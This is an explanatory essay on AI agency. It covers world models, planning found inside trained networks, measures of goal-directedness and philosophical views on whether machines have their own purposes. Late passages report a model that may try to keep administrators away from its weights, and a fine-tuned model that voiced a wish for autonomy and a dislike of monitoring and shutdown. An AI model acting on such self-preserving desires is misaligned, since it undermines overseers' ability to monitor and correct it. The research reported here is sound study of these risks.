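Few computer tasks come with a list of states and probabilities, and a language-model agent does not need one. Such an agent is a language model running in a loop with tools such as a file editor or a web browser. A controlling program gives the model a description of the task and the tools. The model writes out some reasoning, often with a plan, and then requests a tool. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then reads everything so far and writes the next step. The loop continues until the model writes that it has finished or the program stops it.

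Suppose the task is to repair a program that fails one of its tests. The model might plan to read the error message, open the file named in it and correct the faulty line. It does so and reruns the test, but a different error appears because another file relied on the old behaviour. It then revises the plan to include the second file. In the corridor, an agent of this kind might well step right, read that the door is locked, and only then go for the key. It would lose two turns but discover a precondition that nobody had listed for it.

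Learning by trial and error is fine when mistakes do little harm, but much worse when the agent is about to delete the only copy of a file. Some systems therefore predict the results of their actions before acting. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) mentions one called SimuRA, which tests candidate actions on a world model that is itself a language model. More often, according to the same paper, whatever world model an agent has is scattered across its prompts, network weights, tools and controlling code, where people find it hard to inspect or update.

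*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) argues that an agent able to predict the response to an action before taking it in principle does at least as well as one that cannot. That seems right as long as predictions use no resources and the agent ignores them when it should. In practice a prediction takes time, and a confident but wrong one could lead an agent to reject a good action.

### Must a capable agent have a world model?

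The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour could come from constant interaction without internal representations. However, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves, roughly, that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment.

Much depends on the meaning of "model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use "world model" for video generators, simulators and much else, and that one can regard even a policy as containing one implicitly. Richens and colleagues mean something definite, an estimate of the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) whose error stays within a known limit. Their theorem assumes that

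- the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other,
- the agent observes the state fully and does not choose at random, and
- for every goal made of up to n subgoals, it succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

One can then work out each probability from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

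√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for n = 51 and about 0.05 for n = 201. For any failure rate short of certain failure, the limit shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer. So an agent that often fails at very long tasks, but does not fail much more often than necessary, must still contain an accurate model.

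The proof works out the agent's model of its environment from the bets it places. Imagine a sticky door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes. We give the agent a goal it can reach in two ways: step left first and then have at most k of its next 100 pushes succeed, or step right first and then have more than k succeed. With k at 50, a competent agent steps right, and with k at 90 it steps left. If we raise k one at a time, a perfect agent switches from right to left when k reaches about 70, so we can read off the probability without looking inside the agent. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole model.

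Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is only good at goals it must reach with its next action, its choices put no useful limit on the probabilities. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, and that can stay the same while the probabilities vary a good deal.

They tested the method on agents trained in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about competence. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and the average error fell at about the rate in the formula as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

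Two later papers weaken the assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent performs well on average, and shows that an agent that sees only part of its surroundings must have a memory that distinguishes histories with different likely futures. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. The result also covers environments that the agent can't fully observe, which Cifuentes calls somewhat counterintuitive. The goals in the proof refer to the real state of the world, so an agent could reach one without being able to tell. If they referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

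The theorem requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes any task with a mistake that can't be undone. It also excludes our corridor, since the agent can't put the key back. An agent can also satisfy the theorem while being badly wrong, in relative terms, about something that happens one time in ten thousand.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that an agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it. Suppose an agent stores a separate table of values for each of thousands of goals. If it does well at all of them, an observer could extract the probabilities by offering it bets, so it contains a world model in the theorem's sense. Yet if the environment changed, the agent would have to relearn its tables one by one. Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it uses a model to choose its actions.

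### Plans inside trained networks

The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers at DeepMind trained a network called DRC to play it by reward alone, without giving it a world model or a search procedure. The network goes through several rounds of internal computation before each move, and it solves more puzzles if it has to wait a few turns before starting. This behavior suggested planning, though a collection of learned habits might also have produced it.

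In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They then trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict from the network's internal activity the direction from which the agent would next enter each square, if ever, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions from internal activity usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets before the agent had moved.

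The paths grew over successive rounds of computation, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles the network first formed an obvious route that wouldn't work and then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five turns, the arrows predicted its later moves better with each round.

A pattern can predict behaviour without causing it, so Bush and colleagues tested whether changing the network's plan would change what the agent did. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity to erase the short route from the plan and add the first step of the long one. When they altered the last of the network's three layers, the agent itself took the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases, and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6 per cent. Alterations of the same size in random directions had these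 effects in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of cases. Altering the first layer had a weaker effect on boxes, at 56.2 per cent.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. The network holds several grids of numbers, each laid out like the board. A high number on a "down" grid, for example, means a box on that square will go down. In each round, learned weights extend a path by a square or so, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Walls produce negative numbers, which travel back along the path and erase it, so another route can take over. Where two routes compete for a box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

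When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these 59 path sheets carried over from the previous step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent, against 10.5 per cent for the 37 other sheets. To compare equal numbers, they also tried random sets of 37 path sheets, and the share fell by 41.3 per cent. They could also improve the planning by making the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong. The network had been trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, but with this change it solved one of 40 by 40.

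The weights that extend the paths amount to part of a world model, because they represent where a push in each direction takes a box. So training on reward alone, which in the corridor gave a table of stored values, can also produce something close to a planner. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a differently built network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. A network with a memory shaped like the board probably learns to plan more easily.

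A network may also find the right means and then not take them, so identifying its planning mechanism is not enough to predict what it will do. Earlier research had found that Leela's network represents future moves even when it runs without tree search. Sandmann and colleagues examined its preferred move at each layer and found thousands of puzzles in which a middle layer had the winning move but the final output was a different move. In nearly half of the puzzles they studied closely, the winning line ended in checkmate. The look-ahead was working normally, but later layers had shifted towards safer moves, and most of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers counteracted the preference for safety, the network played the correct move in 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

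### Useful behaviour without forecasts

An agent could also get through the corridor by following a list of rules, with no values and no model. If it doesn't have the key, it steps left, or picks up the key if the key is at its position. If it has the key, it steps right. It would finish in six turns every time, and anyone who watched it only in the original corridor could not tell it from a planner.

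Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, uses "consequentialist" only for systems that choose an action because they forecast that it will lead to an outcome they prefer. It calls systems "pseudoconsequentialist" if they behave in some ways as if they did this but make no explicit forecast. For example, a program that has learned the video game Pong may repeat the paddle movements that won before. In a sense it still moves the paddle *because* this wins, but only because earlier wins shaped its habits and the game has stayed the same.

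Natural selection also produces means to ends, but without foresight. Spiders have webs, roughly, because webs catch prey. Over millions of years, spiders whose webs caught more prey left more descendants. Arbital's test case for the difference between selection and foresight is birth control. Genes that made people want sex used to spread because sex led to children, and people still have those desires now that they can prevent the children. Selection takes time to catch up with the change, like the agent that keeps fetching a key it no longer needs.

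A reflex can also result from earlier forecasting. An air conditioner doesn't forecast anything, but the engineer who designed it did, and Leela's first guess at a move comes partly from searches by earlier versions. The spider's web involved no forecasting at any stage. Yet natural selection, which cannot plan, eventually produced people who can. Similarly, rewards for solved puzzles produced a network that plans a box's route before pushing it.

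## When does behaviour show that a system is pursuing an end?

An agent that plans and one that follows a list of rules can take the same steps through a corridor. If only a planner can have an end, we have to look inside the agents to find out which one has an end. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a system has an end if we can predict its behaviour well by attributing one to it, whatever goes on inside. Realists such as the philosopher Nicholas Shea require more than successful prediction.

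Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. We treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what would serve its desires if its beliefs were true. He contrasted it with the physical stance, where we predict behaviour from the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up, and the design stance, where we predict it from how the system was designed to work.

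*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) goes through some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws already explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour. The network that suggests moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a much clearer case for the intentional stance. It plays well even without searching ahead, and "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than a mechanical one, which would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers.

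### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. They call a system a device if we describe it by how it responds to inputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. If both descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent, given the behaviour) = P(behaviour, if agent) / [P(behaviour, if agent) + P(behaviour, if device)]

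They tried it on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move from its last move and whatever is in the square ahead. An agent heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. Each probability is an average over many possible devices or agents, so a description flexible enough to fit anything gets little credit for fitting what happened. Orseau and colleagues report results that work out at roughly these odds:

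| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The slow trip to the blue balloon is better evidence of a goal than the direct trip to the magenta one. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so a device without that goal would be unlikely to get there.

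In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The calculation favoured a device if an agent had to keep the same goal throughout, and an agent if it could occasionally change goals. The answer therefore depends on which agents and devices the observer considers, and Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective in this sense. The calculation also has to favour one description even when both predict poorly. For the random walk, both did worse than giving each of the four moves a probability of a quarter.

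### Would it act differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. It criticises tests that consider only what a system actually does, because they may mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe and stop the water. The rock does not meet the proposed definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

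Suppose a mouse stands on the middle square of three. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, it gets the cheese with probability 0.3. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips with probability 0.75, choosing left gives it a 0.7 chance of getting the cheese. A mouse that is after the cheese will switch to choosing left once it has had enough trials to learn about the ice.

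The same method can separate ends from means. If the experimenters make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, a mouse that wants cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, because its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. If the mouse keeps adjusting, it probably values the position for its own sake.

The thermostat fails this test. If we rewire the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat most trained game-playing programs the same way. The finished program usually won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but retraining it after the change would produce a different program. Language-model agents are harder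 to classify because their weights stay fixed during a task, yet they can read that the heater now cools the room and act accordingly.

This makes the test stricter than Dennett's and harder to carry out. The experimenters must be able to change each causal link and let the system learn of the change. The test can also miscount agents, because it treats a person and a robot assistant working for exactly the same outcome as a single agent.

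### How much better than chance?

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) returns to prediction to measure how goal-directed a system is. Its measure is how much better we can predict the system's choices by assuming it optimises a stated utility function than by treating all its options as equally likely.

A utility function on its own predicts only perfect choices, and few agents are perfect. So for each level of expected utility that a system could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches it while otherwise being as random as possible. This gives a range of model policies, from the best possible to the worst, that assume nothing about the system except how well it does. The score comes from whichever model predicts the real choices best:

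MEG(π) = max over m of E_π[ Σ ( log m(choice, given the situation) − log(1 / number of options) ) ]

- MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. Entropy is a measure of randomness.
- π is the system's actual policy, and E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows it.
- m is one of the model policies for the stated utility function.
- Σ adds up the terms for all the system's decisions.

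For a single decision, the model gives each option a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). If β is zero, all options are equally likely. Increasing β makes the best option more likely, and if β is negative, the worst option is the most likely.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and chooses one of the two paths. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. With logarithms to base 2, the scores are in bits:

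| How often the mouse chooses the cheese | Probability of the cheese path in the best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 1 bit |
| 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.28 bits |
| 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 20% of the time | 0.2 | 0.28 bits |
| Never | 0 | 1 bit |

For the mouse that chooses the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the average logarithm under the best model is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2, or about −0.72. Under chance it is log₂ 0.5, or −1. The difference is 0.28. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so they get 0.19 for this mouse and 0.69 for the one that always chooses the cheese.)

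A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always takes it, because MacDermott and colleagues designed the score to measure how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, and avoiding the cheese every time is no more likely to be an accident than finding it every time. The score therefore seems wrong as a measure of how strongly the mouse pursues cheese. MacDermott and colleagues also offer a signed version, which is negative for any policy that does worse than chance, so the mouse that avoids cheese gets −1. The signed version is better for working out what the mouse is after.

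The score measures how much evidence there is that the mouse is pursuing the cheese, not how much the mouse wants it. Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, but a mouse that took the cheese in all of ten such choices would score 10 bits, because it would have given ten times as much evidence.

The measure can also avoid the old problem that any behaviour maximises some utility function. If utility can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, so MacDermott and colleagues advise measuring goals over outcomes. In particular, they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

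### Cases where the measure may fail

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise several objections to this measure and others like it. Some concern cases in which random behaviour does as well as the best possible behaviour. This happens when a mouse is in a grid that contains no cheese, when a stone can't move, and when a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns. They worry that a definition based on optimal behaviour would count the mouse and the stone as pursuing a goal in these cases.

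The measure handles these cases correctly. The stone has only one option, so its score is log 1 − log 1 = 0. In the grid without cheese, every policy has the same expected utility, and the most random way to reach that utility is to choose at random. Random choice is therefore the only model policy, and the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the score is 0 without cheese, but think the score for the black hole may depend on how the model is set up. As long as both paths have the same utility, though, the same calculation gives 0 there too.

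A score of 0 doesn't show that the mouse has no goal, since every possible mouse would score 0 in a grid without cheese. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that there is none. A mouse that loves cheese but can't smell it may also score 0, and other researchers have developed measures that correct for ability.

Another objection is that we can describe a goal in more or less detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, may want to eat it or only to have it, and may want it now or later. Some of these differences are easy to test. If we put cheddar on one path and brie on the other, a mouse that wants only cheddar will score 1 bit for cheddar, and one that likes both equally will score 0. But we can always think of a finer distinction that we haven't tested.

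An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how this can mislead. An agent had to cross a windy grid beside a cliff to reach a goal. When they enlarged the goal from one square to two, the best possible agent's score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 21.4 in natural units, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it. They also used a program to find the utility function that best fitted the agent's behaviour, and the score for that function fell only from 34.3 to 32.1. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour looked like the pursuit of those squares alone.

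With this measure, a means can also look like an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect its end only through some intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for that state as for the end. An agent working towards a result next week will therefore also seem to be aiming at whatever it needs tomorrow. To tell the two apart, Kenton and colleagues propose breaking the link between them and checking whether the agent still pursues the earlier state. This objection shows that a high score doesn't identify a unique goal, but not that the score is an inaccurate measure of how well a stated goal predicts behaviour.

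Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about several agents is more damaging in practice. Suppose two mice are competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The best policy for each mouse depends on the other's policy, and the causal diagram behind the measure doesn't allow such loops. Methods from game theory can handle them, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If one mouse has fixed habits, we can treat it as part of the other's environment and calculate the score as before. This doesn't work if both keep adapting, as people and AI systems often do when they interact.

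### Many goals, one behaviour

The problem of how finely to describe goals is part of a wider problem. Many different goals would fit an agent's behaviour, even if we watched it forever. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) mentions a well-known extreme case from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in which the reward for everything is zero. Every action is then equally good, so any behaviour is consistent with that reward. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives this explanation a score of 0, since an agent with nothing to gain is as likely to do one thing as another. But other goals predict behaviour just as well as the true one.

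Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which rewards an observer with unlimited data still could not tell apart. One way to construct such rewards is potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, with 0 for states that end the task, and add this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

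γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When the agent leaves a state, it loses what it gained by entering it, after discounting. All routes from the same starting point therefore change in value by the same amount, so the best route stays the best.

In the corridor from the previous section, the agent earned 1 for reaching the goal square and nothing else, and γ was 0.9. Let Φ be 1 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. Now it earns 0.9 for picking up the key and loses 0.1 on each of the next three steps. On the last step it loses 1 because it stops holding the key, and earns 1 for reaching the goal, which makes 0. The route is worth

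0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × (0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66) ≈ 0.59

which is what it was worth before. So we could say that the agent wants to reach the goal square, or that it wants to pick up the key, hates carrying it, and goes to the goal square to get rid of it. Both descriptions fit every step.

Observing the agent in a different environment can help. In the original corridor it can't reach the goal without the key, so its behaviour there doesn't show how much it would value arriving without it. If the agent would value this at 0, it will still fetch the key when we take the door away, while an agent that wants to be on the goal square will go straight there. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments for this reason. Some ambiguity remains, though, because potential shaping leaves the best actions unchanged in every environment. The shaping formula gives a reward of 1 for arriving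 without the key, and an agent with that reward would also go straight to the goal.

An agent's mistakes can be informative too. From a perfect agent's behaviour, we can learn which action is best in each situation, but not how much better it is than the others. If an agent makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, we can infer these differences from how often it makes them, and Skalse and colleagues show that far fewer reward functions then fit its behaviour. But we have to know what kind of mistakes the agent makes. Otherwise, we can't tell whether a mouse that always avoids cheese dislikes it, or wants it and always chooses wrongly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that preferring the simpler explanation isn't enough to settle such cases.

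### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because a score only describes how well a formal model fits a system. Abel and colleagues argue similarly that whether something is an agent depends on a "reference frame", the observer's choices about where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables could be the source of its actions, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves just as if that were its goal, and only some further principle can rule this goal out as meaningless.

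The causal test also depends on modelling choices. Kenton and colleagues note that if we leave the real end out of the causal model, the test will label a means as the end. A learning program with one part that acts and another that predicts rewards counts as two agents in a detailed model and as one in a coarser model.

The results depend on the observer's choices, but they aren't a matter of opinion. Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and we can be right or wrong about either. Similarly, once we have chosen the environment, the options and the utility function, a mouse that takes the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.28 bits, whoever does the calculation. The comparison is imperfect because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, while Abel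 and colleagues leave even a precise definition of their frames to future work.

Some descriptions of a system's goal are also better than others. If a mouse has always found cheese on the left, "it wants cheese" and "it wants to go left" predict its behaviour equally well. When we move the cheese to the right, at most one of them will still predict what the mouse does. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals may be those that keep predicting behaviour when circumstances change. Their own measure doesn't test this, and it can give very different scores to two almost identical policies if their first moves differ and lead to different parts of the environment. We still have to choose which changes to test, but the system's behaviour then determines which goals pass.

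Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right if an objective measure must not depend on the observer's choices, but few measurements in any science would meet that standard. They mainly want researchers to state their assumptions and use these measures only where those assumptions fit, and they don't consider the measures fundamentally misguided. They would prefer to put AI systems in realistic simulations and watch how their behaviour develops. One of their examples is a language model that may be trying to keep administrators away from its weights. Someone running the simulation would still have to decide what counts as trying, and a sensible first test would be to block the model's first method and see whether it finds another.

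## Does a machine need ends of its own?

Measures of goal-directedness do not depend on where a goal came from. A mouse gets its taste for cheese from evolution and a thermostat gets its setting from a householder, but an observer scores both by what they do. Some philosophers think the origin matters a great deal, and that a machine only passes on the ends of the people who build and use it.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss a similar view about language, that language models only transmit what people have written, as a printing press does. This view does not easily explain how a model can make up a new name for a new thing, since no human author used the name that way. The difficulty goes away if the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. Interpretationism, a close relative of Dennett's intentional stance, allows a model to have these attitudes without being conscious, because it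 holds that a system has them if and only if they explain its behaviour well.

Ends raise a parallel problem. An agent told to repair a program may devise its own means, such as a testing tool that nobody had thought of, which no printing press could do. But someone else still gave it the end of repairing the program.

### Purposes from outside

Shea (2026) takes a middle position in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* and defends it at length in "Agency, AI, and acting for a purpose of the agent's own". He argues that organisms and AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, both have purposes, but of fundamentally different kinds. On his view, organisms have purposes of their own, while current AI agents act for purposes that others have imposed on them.

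For Shea, whether a purpose is an agent's own depends on how it arises. In nature, he thinks, purposes arise in synergy with goal-directed behaviour. Building webs, for example, helps keep web-building spiders in existence, and no outsider had to want this. A route-finding program may reliably avoid traffic jams, but it does so because a driver wants to get home on time.

An AI system does not get a purpose of its own merely by pursuing a goal its designers never intended. Shea thinks such systems still lack what organisms have, but he doesn't think the difference depends on biology as such. AI systems could acquire purposes of their own, and he sees tiny hints of this already. Developers could instead keep building more powerful tools, leaving living things as the only source of purpose.

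The evolutionary biologist Erik Svensson would object to the starting point, because he rejects the concepts of agency and natural purpose in his field (*Why agency and natural purpose should be kept out of evolutionary biology*, 2026). If he is right, calling survival the spider's own purpose may add nothing to the fact that selection favoured building webs. People would still have purposes in the ordinary sense of wanting things, so Shea could contrast machines with people, or with animals that have minds, but not with living things in general.

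### Goals and staying alive

The philosopher Tom Cochrane goes further in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026), where he says it is misleading to call current AI systems agents at all. Mental states are about something, such as a sandwich or tomorrow's weather, and in his view picking something out is a task, which requires a goal. So whether a machine has a mind depends on whether it has goals of its own. A thermostat regulates the temperature and a book refers to things, but neither has the goal of doing so. People have those goals and use these objects to achieve them.

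Cochrane accepts that an AI agent can develop complex subgoals that nobody expected, but he calls them "literally meaningless" without the aims of the people who program and instruct it. He compares them to a footballer's subgoal of running past a defender, which makes sense only because she is trying to score. Making a ball cross a line, in turn, counts as scoring only in a game of football.

The football example shows that a subgoal depends on a larger goal, but not that the larger goal has to start with the player. A girl whose father makes her play still runs past the defender to score. Cochrane could answer that she has her own reason for obeying him, such as wanting to please him, and that a machine has nothing like this. He thinks living things can generate their own goals because their mental activity develops out of the processes that constantly rebuild their bodies and keep them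 alive. For example, someone who is hungry at lunchtime goes to a bakery because she cares about satisfying her hunger.

In *Does AI Have The Wrong Logic For Life?*, Frank (2026) similarly describes living things as autonomous agents that create and maintain themselves and make their own goals. He borrows the neurobiologist Francisco Varela's contrast between a logic of autonomy and a "logic of control", the engineer's outside view of a thing's parts and how they interact.

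Cochrane argues that a real agent's goals do not come from humans and that they grow out of keeping a body alive. Sheepdogs show that these two conditions are separate. Breeders selected them for their urge to herd, and shepherds direct that urge with a whistle, yet few people would say that a sheepdog has no goals of its own. If it has them because it is alive, then goals that come from humans can still be an agent's own, and Cochrane's argument depends entirely on the living body.

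It is less clear why a body should be necessary. A woman on hunger strike pursues a political end against the needs of her body. Her ability to have ends may well have developed from keeping a body alive, but she can now use that ability to pursue other ends. Cochrane would need a further argument to show that nothing could acquire the ability in another way.

### What does a chatbot want?

For interpretationists, a borrowed goal can be as real as any other. *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, applies this view to chatbots. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026) summarise it in *Where is the Mind?*, Goldstein and Lederman attribute desires to the model as it runs in a single conversation, because a model as a whole behaves too differently across conversations for one set of desires to predict it well. Within a conversation, the model tends to be helpful, honest and harmless,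 because developers train it to be, and it also takes on goals from its prompt. If a user asks it for the cheapest flight, we can predict that it will compare prices but won't steal a stranger's card details.

These desires come from developers and users, but attributing them to the chatbot still predicts its behaviour. An interpretationist can therefore agree with Cochrane about where the goals came from and still say that the chatbot has them. Others may want stronger evidence. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for both internal representations and robust dispositions to act, and they find the data on these dispositions inconclusive.

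Beckmann and Butlin object that training and prompts, as Goldstein and Lederman describe them, don't account for some of what chatbots seem to want. Over a long conversation about its own experience, a chatbot may start to describe itself as a conscious being, although the user never told it to play one. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this character Aura. Beckmann and Butlin also describe a study in which researchers trained a model to claim to be conscious, using only 600 short answers. The model then also expressed a desire for autonomy and a dislike of monitoring and shutdown.

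These characters have a basis inside the model. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which a model had become Aura and altered the internal activity stored from its earlier replies, leaving the text unchanged. They asked the model "who are you?" ten times with and without the alteration. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the alteration and a "language model" every time with it.

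When the model expresses a desire for autonomy that nobody requested, it is hard to see whose aim it is transmitting. It may be repeating something common in the human writing it learned from. In that case the content of the desire has a human source even though no human wanted the model to have it, much as a mistranslation can contain a thought that neither author nor translator meant to express. So "the goal came from people" can mean that someone intended the goal, as with Cochrane's thermostat, or only that someone's words caused it.

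### Acting for reasons

In the earlier paper *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Patrick Butlin (2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that systems trained by supervised learning are not. In supervised learning, a system learns to match the correct answers in its training data, for instance by labelling photographs as cats or dogs. Both kinds of system learn to respond differently to different inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to instrumental value, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. Labelling one photograph correctly doesn't help with the next, whereas the agent in the corridor learns to step away from the goal square because the step leads to the key.

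Butlin also argues that some of these agents act for reasons. Suppose the agent in the corridor plans with a world model, and steps left because it represents the fact that having the key will let it through the door. Given its goal, that fact counts in favour of stepping left, so the agent acts for a reason.

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replies that a system can calculate in this way without acting for a reason. When a woman reaches for a cup, her brain may calculate the likely results of different movements. She can't experience these calculations or think about them, and it would be odd to call them her reasons. Dung proposes that an agent acts for reasons if it can combine its beliefs and revise them in light of evidence, and can also reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether a system's reasons could be its own in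 some simpler way.

Dung is probably closer to what philosophers usually mean by acting for a reason. But Butlin's argument covers most of what instrumental rationality requires, since it shows how an agent can represent what makes an action a good means to a given goal. The agent could choose to go left without being told to, even though its designers chose the reward.

### Agency in five dimensions

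Dung thinks that disputes like this one run several abilities together, and he describes agency along five dimensions instead.

| Dimension | What raises it | Little or none | More |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Aiming for a state in many situations; at a higher level, choosing actions by the value of their outcomes | Pocket calculator | Chess engine |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt; relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Television | Cat |
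| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | Chatbot that only writes text | Goal-directed robot |
| Planning | Learning that some states are useful for reaching others; planning further ahead | Bacterium | Scrub jay |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs and reflecting on one's reasons | Bacterium | Person |

All the other dimensions depend on a minimal degree of goal-directedness. Beyond that minimum, a system can score high on any one of them and low on the rest. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, score low on efficacy and high on everything else. A language-model agent that edits files scores higher on efficacy than a chatbot that only writes text, though the agent still needs someone to give it a task.

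In Dung's scheme, having ends of one's own falls mainly under autonomy. A cat acquires new preferences during its life that nobody gave it, and Dung counts this towards its autonomy. But a machine that takes every goal from its users could still plan very well. None of Dung's dimensions of agency requires a particular origin, so an agent could come from evolution, design or something else. He also defines them all without mentioning conscious experience. His scheme rates a language-model agent very differently from a thermostat, while Cochrane's test treats them alike.

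### An employee's goals

People also work for ends that others have set. Longreads' *What Is Claude?* (2026) quotes a description of Anthropic's model Claude as "like a contractor who builds what their clients want", within limits. Employees are a good test of whether the source of an end affects how skilfully someone pursues it.

Suppose a supermarket hires Ana to reduce the amount of food it throws away. She has never cared about food waste and took the job for the pay. Her colleague Ben had campaigned against waste for years before he applied. Rain is likely on Saturday and usually reduces strawberry sales, so both of them would cut the order by a third. If they have the same information and reason in the same way, their orders are equally good. *Two ways of relating to (and acting for) reasons* argues that a full account of acting for reasons must include how agents relate to their reasons,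 and that one way is to take the reasons as their own. Ben does this and Ana may not, but their orders lead to the same amount of waste.

Ben may try harder and stay late to check a delivery, which would make him more effective but no better at working out what to order. Ana might also only claim to have adopted the supermarket's goal. If the supermarket measures waste by what goes into its bins, she could meet her target by hiding spoiled fruit in the staff canteen. This would be a good way to keep her job even though it wouldn't reduce waste, so her employer would be wrong to conclude that she is bad at planning.

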